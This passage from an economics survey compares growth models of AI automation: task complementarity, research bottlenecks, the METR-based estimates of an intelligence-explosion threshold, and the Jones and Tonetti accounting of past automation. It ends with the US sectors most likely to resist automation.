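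Complementarity here makes a bottleneck costly, but it also keeps the economy performing the bottleneck task and so generating data about it. If tasks are very good substitutes (σ above 5 when η is 0.2), firms may concentrate on tasks with plentiful data and leave the others to people for ever. The result supports Coey's objection to Jones and Tonetti, that an expensive bottleneck attracts efforts to remove it.

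However, full automation can be very slow to arrive. If the amount of capital is fixed, the human share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1 − η)), where t is time. At η = 0.2, each halving of the share takes 15 times as long as the process has already lasted. In one simulation, automation is rapid until machines do about 95 per cent of tasks and then slows progressively. With capital fixed, long-run output is inversely proportional to the human share, so growth fades towards zero even as the economy approaches full automation.

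Farboodi and colleagues find, however, that output becomes infinite in finite time when firms can build more machines, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. More machines produce more output, which generates more data, and the data improve all machines and extend automation to new tasks. Wages stagnate in the long run.

Data from one task can also help with another, as when a model trained to write emails gets better at writing advertising copy. If a chain of such spillovers links every task to every other, machines eventually take over all tasks whatever the value of σ. Automation can still spread unevenly, moving quickly through a data-rich core while people do most of the work elsewhere. A few industries would then advance very quickly while total output grew little.

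All these results assume that machine productivity at every task rises without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues show that when tasks are complements, the exact form of this relationship does not matter, but the absence of a limit does. The assumption may fail for some tasks, since even a million recordings of horn quintets would not help a machine satisfy listeners who want to see five people play. Unlimited learning is a more reasonable guess for tasks that are merely difficult, such as rewiring an old house.

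### Work that growth can do without

People might keep playing the horn quintet themselves without limiting growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work using computing power.

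As computing power expands, the economy in his model automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep doing some of the supplementary work. Output becomes the sum of what computing and labour each contribute, much like Trammell and Korinek's Y = AK + BL, and growth comes from computing. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income falls to zero, even though wages need not.

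Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that growth may not need many of today's jobs, and that machines may never take them over because computing power has more valuable uses than replacing every receptionist. The fact that people still do many jobs therefore does not show that growth will be slow.

A CES function with a single σ for all tasks cannot represent this distinction. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and any task that never improves eventually holds back the rest. Restrepo allows for tasks whose output can stay constant while total output keeps growing, such as Baumol's stately houses and hand-worked furniture. Education and health care seem different, because people want more of them as they get richer. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's economic definition of AGI but describe his predictions as being about a world with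 both AGI and abundant computing power. If machines still cannot do some bottleneck work, the first step of his argument fails.

### Bottlenecks inside research

The feedback argument depends on AI speeding up research, but research has bottlenecks of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and must complete many complementary tasks to make progress. He asks how much faster the laboratory would advance if machines improved.

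The table gives his answers for σ = 0.5 between research tasks, assuming that a third of research spending initially goes to machines and other non-labour inputs and that these inputs perform half of the tasks.

| Change in machines | Initial speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at every task they already do | 2.25-fold |
| Infinitely productive at half of those tasks | 1.44-fold |
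| Take over all human tasks, but are no better than today's machines | 2.25-fold |
| Take over 25% of human tasks and are infinitely productive | 4-fold |
| Take over 90% of human tasks and are infinitely productive | 225-fold |

The second row takes into account that AI cannot replace telescopes, particle accelerators or buildings. The last two rows show that the speed-up depends far more on how many tasks machines can do than on how well they do a few of them. A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of human research tasks, however capable they are. If they take over 80 per cent, they need to be only about ten times as productive as machines are now.

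These figures are hard to reconcile with the 13 per cent threshold. At σ = 0.5, machines that took over 13 per cent of human research tasks and were infinitely productive would speed research up about threefold. This gain would be large, but it would be finite and happen only once, and most of it would come from machines getting better at tasks they already do. The low threshold therefore depends heavily on assuming an elasticity of one.

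As evidence for the value of 0.5, Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found complements in every field and a median value of about 0.5. They estimated it from differences between people on research teams, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Fields also vary in how much of the work is thinking. Jones expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously but drug development much less, because experiments are a large part of drug development.

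He adds that bottlenecks can apply at two levels. Slow research tasks hold back progress within a field, and slowly advancing fields hold back the economy. An explosion in AI software would therefore not be enough for a take-off in total output. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing narrow capabilities, such as doing well at AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economic work requires.

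Jones's model leaves out the feedback loops because it fixes the laboratory's budget and takes the quality of its machines as given. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models such a loop with complementary tasks and asks whether AI progress could accelerate indefinitely if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers were fixed. In his model, "capability" is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much of that work a given amount of computing power produces.

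Tadepalli finds that both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI work does not grow. He reduces the requirement to two ratios, both of which have to exceed one:

growth of efficiency / growth of research input

shrinkage of the human share of tasks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input]

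The second ratio applies the ceiling from the beginning of this section to research. In Tadepalli's model, progress can explode even though the human share never reaches zero, because the share can shrink quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling. Aghion and colleagues' condition that machines do everything is therefore stricter than necessary, as long as no group of tasks stays unautomated forever.

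Tadepalli estimates capability using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and an AI's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work still done by people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the horizon to better software rather than more computing power. With σ = 0.61, these estimates give a capability ratio of 3.45, well above one.

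The efficiency ratio is only 1.07. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs across their published ranges, both ratios exceed one in 49 per cent of cases, and the efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten, and that uncertainty alone accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome.

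The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks. It extrapolates the distribution of task lengths among 96 test tasks to much longer tasks. METR chose those tasks for testing AI, and they may include too few of the long, ill-defined problems that take up a senior researcher's year. The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments. If experiments are a strong complement to thinking, a fixed stock of chips could stop the loop even if both ratios exceed one.

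Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a somewhat more cautious estimate. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports from AI engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, but has been rising. They also list human judgement, data and computing power for experiments as possible bottlenecks. Neither calculation is precise enough to show whether the loop will sustain itself, but both put it close enough to the threshold that better data could change the answer.

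### The assumptions that divide the models

Most of these models share the same basic equations, so their different conclusions come from what goes into them:

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Tasks left to people | Capital or computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | One | None in software research, 95% elsewhere | Grows with output | Singularity within six years |
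| Davidson and colleagues, with bottlenecks | Below one | Shrink fast enough | Grows with output | Explosive growth |
| Farboodi and colleagues, fixed capital | Below one | Shrink towards zero, ever more slowly | Fixed | Growth fades |
| Farboodi and colleagues, growing capital | Below one | Shrink towards zero | Grows with output | Explosive growth |
| Restrepo | Differs between kinds of work | Only supplementary work | Expands | Growth follows computing power |
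| Benjamin Jones, research only | Below one | A fixed share | Fixed research budget | A finite speed-up |
| Tadepalli, AI research only | 0.61 | Shrink towards zero | Fixed | Explosive if both ratios exceed one |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters most while people still do much of the work. If it equals one, a small amount of automation can set off explosive growth. If it is below one, the outcome depends on how quickly the human share of work shrinks relative to how quickly machine work grows. Charles Jones and Tonetti expect that share to shrink slowly, whereas Davidson and colleagues show what follows if it shrinks quickly.

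The models also differ on whether output can be used to produce more of what is scarce. Farboodi and colleagues get fading or explosive growth from the same tasks and data, depending only on whether firms can build more machines. In research, the equivalent issue is whether a laboratory can increase its experiments as easily as its AI researchers. Both cases also depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, since strong feedback can still die out if each advance takes much more effort than the last.

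Some essential tasks may never be automated. In the models of Tadepalli and of Farboodi and colleagues, the human share falls towards zero, and in Restrepo's it stops falling only where the remaining work is inessential. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of AI research tasks were essential and always needed people. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the explosion would eventually stop, but only after research capacity had risen to about 2,200 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. At σ = 0.3, it would stop at 72 times.

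## What past automation implies in the Jones and Tonetti model

In most of these models, a take-off depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimated that people did about 67 per cent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023, so the human share halved roughly every 40 years. They then built a growth model to fit that history and ran it forward.

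The NBER released the current version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November. Unless otherwise dated, the figures below come from the March 2026 draft, which carried a warning that its numbers might change.

### Dating the automation of tasks

Most of the data are official statistics on output, TFP, and the shares of income that go to capital and labour. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four narrower sectors from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and publishing (which includes software).

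No statistical office records which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each sector, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They first asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, such as assembling engines, fitting windscreens and managing the factory. Each task had to be one that people could do and that already existed around 1950. They then asked what percentage of each task machines performed in years roughly a decade apart, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

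In the model, the automated share of tasks in private business rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. In recent years the share is above 85 per cent in computers and about half in retail. The automation rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, matters most in what follows. It averages 1.7 per cent in private business and has fallen slightly since 2000.

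These estimates are probably too high. A list of tasks that all existed in 1950 leaves out newer work such as repairing computers, much of which people still do. ChatGPT was also instructed not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised. The work was still rough in March: in the printed instructions for motor vehicles, ChatGPT is asked to allow for the fraction of farms that have automated each task.

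### Why switching to a machine adds nothing at first

Suppose a task costs a firm $1,000 a week in wages, and a machine that can do it costs $1,500 a week but gets 5 per cent cheaper every year. After about eight years the machine also costs about $1,000 a week, and the firm switches. At first the switch saves nothing. Ten years later the machine costs about $600 a week, and the whole saving has come from improvements made after the switch.

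Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for the economy as a whole. If machines improve smoothly, firms automate each task when using a machine costs the same as using labor, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP growth. The gains come later, because the task is now done by machines, which improve quickly, rather than by people, who improve slowly.

The proof assumes that machines improve smoothly. If a machine goes from being unable to do a task to doing it for a tenth of the wage, the firm gains at once. Such a jump may be more typical of new AI models than of looms or tractors. If so, the historical accounting leaves out one source of growth from AI.

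### The gap between machines and people

The same logic allows Jones and Tonetti to rewrite TFP growth as

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Here "improvement" means annual productivity growth at a task. The baseline, which applies to every task, is human improvement plus progress from other sources, such as better products. Tasks done by machines improve faster than the baseline by the amount in brackets.

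To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start with labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per hour adjusted for labour's share of income. In private business it grew by 2.3 per cent a year. It can grow because people get better at their tasks, because of other progress, or because automation concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks. If the automation rate is x and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, that concentration adds x/(1 − σ) to growth. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 percentage points a year, slightly more than the total, so the baseline is about −0.1 per cent a year.

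TFP in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and capital received 35 per cent of income. Machines must therefore have improved faster than people by (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or 3.6 percentage points a year using Jones and Tonetti's unrounded figures.

A baseline near zero implies that people have barely improved at their tasks in 70 years, unless other sources of productivity got worse. This is less surprising given that official TFP figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today, working without a computer, would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix.

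One piece of supporting evidence doesn't depend on ChatGPT. Capital-augmenting productivity, the counterpart of labour's productivity, fell by 1.0 per cent a year in private business, a pattern that the economist Alwyn Young had already found in American data. Automation is a plausible explanation because it spreads machines over more tasks, leaving fewer for each, whereas it would be strange if machines were getting worse. But the fall doesn't show that the rate of automation was 1.7 per cent.

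The calculation also assumes that the tasks being automated use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking and seeing. People are slow at the hard tasks, so those tasks take up many hours and firms automate them early. If the assumption holds, the baseline is at most −0.1 and the gap is at least 3.6 points.

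The results differ a good deal between sectors:

| Sector | TFP growth a year | Automation rate | Baseline, at most | Machine–human gap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points |
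| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points |

Computers are the exception, with up to 9.0 of the 12.8 percentage points of annual TFP growth belonging to the baseline, which automation does not explain. Workers in chip factories can hardly have become 9 per cent better at their tasks every year, so most of this baseline growth presumably comes from product improvements that the model does not account for.

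### What would have happened without further automation

Although switching a task from people to machines adds nothing at first, Jones and Tonetti find that the economy would have lost most of its productivity growth if switching had stopped in 1950. In their counterfactual, machines take on no new tasks after that year but keep improving at the old ones at the historical pace. TFP growth in private business would then have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 per cent. After 73 years, TFP would have been about 12 per cent above its 1950 level, whereas it actually grew about 2.4-fold.

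The loss occurs because the capital share shrinks when machines improve without taking on new tasks. In this imagined history, the share falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 per cent. Machines still improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but by then that advantage applies to almost none of the economy's costs.

The loss is between 50 and 57 per cent in motor vehicles, retail and software, partly because the freeze starts only in 1987 in these sectors and has less time to take effect. It is 28 per cent in agriculture, even though that freeze also starts in 1950, because farming has the smallest gap between machines and people and a high capital share, which takes longer to erode. The loss is 20 per cent in computers because the baseline is so large.

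So the contribution of automation to past growth can be zero or 87 per cent, depending on whether one counts the later improvement of the machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts it at around half of past economic growth. Dividing a loss of 1.0 point by growth in income per person, which is 2 per cent a year, rather than by TFP growth gives roughly the same share.

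Jones and Tonetti concede that the freeze is an accounting exercise. If machines had been confined to the tasks of 1950, researchers would presumably have changed what they worked on, and machines would not have improved at the same pace. The finding still implies that past growth came mainly from extending machines to new tasks. An AI that became far better at tasks already automated would therefore add much less to growth than one that automated new tasks.

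### From the accounting to a forecast

The forward model adds a stock of ideas. A fixed fraction of output funds research, which produces ideas that make machines and people more productive. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

New ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. In the long run, research spending has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1 per cent a year. Each 1 per cent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 per cent more productive at their tasks, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. The same increase makes machines 4.13 per cent more productive in the version of the model fitted to private business's gap of 3.6 points, and 9.96 per cent more productive in the version fitted to the computer sector's gap of 9.5 points.

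Research in the model uses ordinary output, so a single automation process covers both research and everything else. The model therefore cannot represent the sequence Davidson and colleagues simulated, in which machines take over all software research while people still do most other work.

The strength of the flywheel is a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). If total output, and with it research spending, grows by 1 per cent, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ per cent. The formula is

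Φ = 1/3 × [0.5 + k × s/(1 − s)]

The one-third reflects how hard ideas are to find, k is 4.13 or 9.96, and s is the long-run capital share, which is 36 per cent in the model. These values give a Φ of 0.95 for the private business version and 2.06 for the computer version.

Growth explodes when Φ is above one. When Φ is below one, the loop can sustain growth only if the population grows. If the population grows at a rate n, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1 − Φ). With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing by 1 per cent a year, that is 19 per cent a year.

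A long-run growth rate of 19 per cent is startling for the version meant to continue the past, but it depends heavily on population growth. It would be 9.5 per cent if the population grew by 0.5 per cent, and zero if the population were constant. Φ is also sensitive to small changes, and exceeds one if the gap between machines and people is 3.9 points instead of 3.6. In the January 2026 draft, where the gap was at least 5 points, Jones and Tonetti reported a Φ above one for their main version. The accounting is not precise enough to settle whether growth would eventually explode if automation continued as before. This hardly matters for this century, because growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is just above or just below one.

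### The three long-run cases

History shows how quickly machines took over the first 81 per cent of tasks, but not what will happen to the last few. Jones and Tonetti therefore run each version of the model in three ways.

If machines eventually take over every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent and output becomes infinite at a finite date. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, capital's share eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline case, the share of tasks people do approaches zero but never reaches it, capital's share settles at 36 per cent, and whether growth explodes depends on Φ.

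In the private business version, growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. The human share was still 19 per cent in 2023. Falling at 1.7 per cent a year, it would take over a century to reach 3 per cent, and until it gets close, it makes little difference whether the final 3 per cent can be automated. Neither slow growth nor a mild acceleration over the next few decades would therefore show whether some human work is a permanent bottleneck or an explosion in growth is coming.

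At the computer sector's automation rate of 4.2 per cent, the same fall takes about 44 years, so the cases diverge around mid-century.

### Two simulated futures

The simulations start in 2020. Growth means growth in income per person, and the "trend" is what income per person would have been if it had grown at a constant 2 per cent a year.

| | Fitted to private business | Fitted to computers |
|---|---|---|
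| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | About 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income relative to trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Far in the future, and only with full automation | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The first future is barely distinguishable from ordinary growth. An extra 13 per cent over 40 years amounts to 0.3 percentage points a year.

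Only part of even this modest acceleration comes from the flywheel. Since the measured baseline was −0.1 per cent and Jones and Tonetti assumed that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, they had to set progress from other sources at −0.6 per cent. They then let this drag fade slowly to zero, which by itself eventually raises growth by at least 0.6 percentage points, more than the whole acceleration expected by 2075. They do not explain why a drag that lasted 70 years should disappear.

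In the second future, growth explodes, but more slowly than a Φ of 2 might suggest. A simplified equation with the same Φ and initial growth reaches infinity after 23 years. The full model takes about 40, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the tasks people still have to do.

In the computer column, the simulation has the American economy growing by more than 4 per cent per person from 2020, which did not happen. The dates are better read as years counted from when machines everywhere start improving as they do in the computer sector. If that happened in 2026, growth would approach 10 per cent in about 2046.

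The fast simulation uses the computer sector's 9.5-point gap but leaves out its baseline of up to 9.0 per cent a year, which was the larger part of the sector's TFP growth. It therefore doesn't make the whole economy grow like the computer industry, although Jones and Tonetti describe it that way. Leaving out the baseline seems reasonable, since few industries can shrink their product as chipmakers did, but it means that the simulation is not an upper limit on what the computer sector's history would imply.

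Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between. Moll and Imas (2026) also expect an intermediate outcome in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They are very optimistic about AI's abilities, but consider growth above 10 per cent within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economy, Jones (2026) accepts that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to an author's note, Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.

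### How much depends on the automation rate

In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate the key "weak link" in their own results. Their robustness checks for private business bear this out:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machine–human gap, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
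| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

The estimates vary with σ, but the conclusion stays the same. Even when σ is 0.1, more than half of TFP growth depends on extending automation. When σ is 0.5, the share is above 100 per cent, meaning that TFP would have fallen without it.

Halving the automation rate removes the result, because the gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell of the table blank, but their formula implies that the guaranteed loss from freezing automation would then be at most about 3 per cent of TFP growth. In software the gap turns negative, at −1.0. Since all of these are lower bounds, automation might still have been very important, but the data would no longer show that it was.

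An error of that size is quite possible. If machines did a third of tasks in 1950, the rate would be half as high if they did 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 per cent. It is hard to see how a person or a machine could rule out 64 per cent from a list of equally weighted tasks. The column also tests the assumption about labour costs. If the tasks that firms automated used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the gap would change by as much as if the rate were halved.

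The forecast is just as sensitive. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that links Φ to measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ [human improvement + x/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

Φ is about 1 when human improvement is 0.5 per cent, the automation rate x is 1.7 per cent, σ is 0.3 and total output grows by 3 per cent a year. Halving x lowers Φ to about 0.6, and long-run growth in income per person falls to 1.3 per cent a year, below today's rate. Raising x to 2 per cent increases Φ to 1.1, and growth eventually explodes. If x stays at 1.7 per cent, Φ is 0.8 when σ is 0.1 and 1.3 when σ is 0.5.

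The slower result should not be taken too literally. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, something else produced most of the growth since 1950, but the forward model assumes that other sources of progress will contribute nothing. A forecaster who accepted the lower automation rate would need a model that includes those sources.

Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain standard errors. Repetition would show how much ChatGPT's answers vary, but it would not reveal a bias that affects all of them. Detecting such a bias would require checking a sample of tasks against factory records, time-use studies or old job descriptions.

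The results have changed between drafts, though less than these sensitivities might suggest. In the main version, income in 2060 was 19 per cent above trend in the January draft and 13 per cent above it in March. The slides Jones showed at Stanford in May put the corresponding gain at 15 per cent. The fast version changed more, with growth 20 years into the simulation rising from 9.6 per cent in March to 13 per cent in May. The slow version has been fairly stable because it starts from actual growth of 2 per cent and growth accelerates only gradually in every draft.

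### The objection to fixed tasks

The set of tasks in the model never changes. Bayesian Investor questions this assumption, among others, and it seems odd for an economy in which many people do jobs that did not exist in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti reply that technology mostly brings new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In the model, each new method raises productivity at tilling. They also point out that when tasks are complements, adding one that production needs can lower output, because it creates another possible weak link. They tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and found that it was much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions.

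This simplification works well for farming and less well for medicine, where a heart transplant isn't really a new way of doing something that doctors did in 1900. It isn't obvious which way the simplification biases the forecast, because new products would slow growth if they needed human attention but speed it up if they let buyers avoid an expensive human service.

Coey objects to something else the model holds fixed, arguing that an expensive bottleneck would attract research of its own. The criticism is accurate, since Jones and Tonetti do keep the relative difficulty of tasks constant. But they chose those difficulties to match the spread of automation from 1950 to 2023, when firms already had strong reasons to work on their most expensive bottlenecks. The measured rate of 1.7 per cent therefore includes whatever targeted research achieved in that period. Coey's objection is strongest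 if AI makes such research much easier to redirect than it used to be.

Coey also objects that people and AI often share a task. The paper handles this by dividing the work into smaller tasks. When an accountant uses a spreadsheet, the machine does the arithmetic and the accountant does the rest. A better spreadsheet still makes the accountant more productive and better paid, because the two tasks are complements. ChatGPT's instructions were likewise to split partly automated tasks into subtasks. This approach covers tools that take over a step, but not tools that make a person better at the steps they keep, such as an AI tutor that trains a nurse.

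### History as a guide to general-purpose AI

Bayesian Investor mainly objects that the historical trend is based on machines that each did one thing. He argues that about a decade ago AI began to learn in ways that transfer between tasks, too recently for the effect to appear in the data. Four of the six series end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. He cites METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, and expects the same pattern in physical work. He predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest simulation he discusses.

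He also believes that the model would produce his result under his assumptions, and the arithmetic supports this. When the capital share is steady, income per person grows at roughly the rate of human improvement plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 per cent requires x to be about 21 per cent, which halves the human share about every three and a half years. That is 12 times the historical rate in private business and five times the rate in computers. Growth this fast also requires enough machines to do the work.

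Jones and Tonetti included the computer version because AI might depart from past trends. But the computer sector's automation rate is also a historical average, the fastest among the sectors they measured. Their accounting covers only what earlier machines did, so it cannot rule out a rate of 21 per cent.

The argument for slower change must rest on other evidence, such as Jones's example of self-driving cars. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Electricity and computers likewise took about 50 years to change the economy. Bayesian Investor replies that self-driving cars had to wait for general-purpose learning, that this now exists, and that the remaining work on robots is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. METR's evidence can't be used to settle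 the disagreement, because its tests cover only work done on a computer. If Bayesian Investor is right that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, the automation rate should rise far above 4 per cent within a few years of then.

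## Which activities may resist automation, and how large they are

How high output can rise depends on how much of the economy resists automation, and how long that limit lasts depends on why. Some activities resist because they need physical skill in unpredictable places, others because customers want a human being or the law reserves the work for people. Land, energy and materials would limit output even if machines did all the work.

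### Physical skill in unpredictable places

Repairing a leaking toilet is harder for a machine than preparing a tax return, partly because no two bathrooms are alike. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from Restrepo's model, in which AI can do any work given enough computing power, and assumes that physical tasks need far more of it than mental ones. If an essential physical task needs an infinite amount, people will always do it. If the amount is very large but finite, the bottleneck is temporary, because computing power keeps growing.

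In Bara's example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations if the work is mental and 10²¹ if it is physical. Computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines become able to do all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical work after 92.

The 92-year wait for physical work is not a usable forecast. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year. With the per-second figure, the wait falls to about six years. But the example also assumes a workforce of only about 500,000. With a workforce the size of America's, the wait is about 35 years, or ten if computing power doubles every year. Even with a permanent physical bottleneck, output in this example would still grow by about 10 per cent a year, because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work at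 one. If the elasticity were below one, growth would fade.

Computing power may not be what holds robots back. Bayesian Investor blames ordinary hardware engineering, but thinks better software is starting to make up for clumsy robot hands, and cites two research projects, ALOHA Unleashed and π0. Such projects are good evidence about dexterity but weaker evidence about work in a stranger's attic, where a robot also has to cope with whatever it finds. Nothing known about physical work makes it permanently unsuitable for machines, so its resistance to automation is probably temporary, though it is very uncertain when it will end.

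### Customers who want a person

Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives two examples of services in which customers may want a human. Young children need love and affection, which a robot could not give them even if it could feed them and change their nappies. Machines already make excellent coffee, but many people still pay for someone to operate the machine.

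Resistance to automation is likely to last longer in some of these cases than in others. In childcare, it could well be permanent, because much of what parents pay for is the carer's attention, just as the players' time is part of what the audience pays for in Baumol's quintet. The barista's job depends more on price. Suppose that $2 of a $5 coffee pays for the barista's time. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of everything else in the cup, the coffee would cost $23, compared with $3 from a machine. Customers would be richer too, and some would pay, but their willingness to pay a small premium today is weak evidence of how many would pay a large one.

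Bayesian Investor accepts that dementia care and sport may never be automated, but adds that neither is needed to expand Elon Musk's business empire. Factories and power stations can indeed multiply without more carers, but total output includes care, so the Baumol effect could still slow overall growth.

### Laws and licences

A law can keep people in a job long after machines can do it. If a prescription needs a doctor's signature, the supply of doctors limits the supply of prescriptions, however good the software is. Legislators sometimes change such rules. Many American states now let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, treat patients without a doctor's supervision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) expects nurse practitioners to be the fastest-growing health care occupation between 2024 and 2034.

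Rules that protect a service from automation last as long as voters and professions want them to. As other things get cheaper, the cost of a protected service stands out more, which strengthens the case for changing the rule. But the people whose wages depend on the rule also have more to lose. Some rules, such as a requirement that a human judge pass sentence, may survive because people value them for their own sake.

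### Land, energy and materials

Energy is a bottleneck that investment can relieve, though slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in utilities to grow by 9.8 per cent between 2025 and 2035, faster than in any other major sector. Nearly all the new jobs are in electric power, where AI is adding to demand. In the Bureau's projections for 2024–34, the four fastest-growing of 292 detailed industries are all connected with renewable generation.

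Supply may still lag behind demand. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, October 2026), the Oxford economist Ian Goldin argues that data centres could push up energy prices, which would keep inflation and interest rates higher than they would otherwise be. He also describes a growing revolt among local residents, who object to the centres' noise and water use and see few long-term jobs in return. Such opposition can delay a project by years even where fuel and equipment are available.

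Land in a particular place is a more lasting limit. Robots could build taller blocks of flats in Manhattan, but the land there would still be limited. Materials fall in between, because better mining and recycling can increase the supply.

Employment figures are a poor guide to these limits. Utilities account for only 0.4 per cent of American jobs, and mining, oil and gas for another 0.3 per cent, yet a shortage of electricity would affect nearly every other sector.

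### The size of the main candidates

Five private sectors contain most of the activities that people usually expect to resist automation. The GDP shares below are based on value added, which is the value of a sector's output minus what it buys from other sectors.

| Private sector | Share of US GDP | Share of US jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| Construction | 4.2% | 4.9% |
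| Hotels and restaurants | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Other services, such as repairs, hairdressing and laundries | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Education | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Total | 18.2% | 33.2% |

The job shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The GDP shares are for various quarters between mid-2025 and mid-2026. *Value Added by Industry* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), puts health care, social assistance and education together at 8.7 per cent of GDP. The share for other services also comes from BEA figures. The construction share is 4.2 per cent, which is value added of $1,374 billion a year from the BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) series divided by the GDP total in FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. The shares for education and for hotels and restaurants are calculated the same way.

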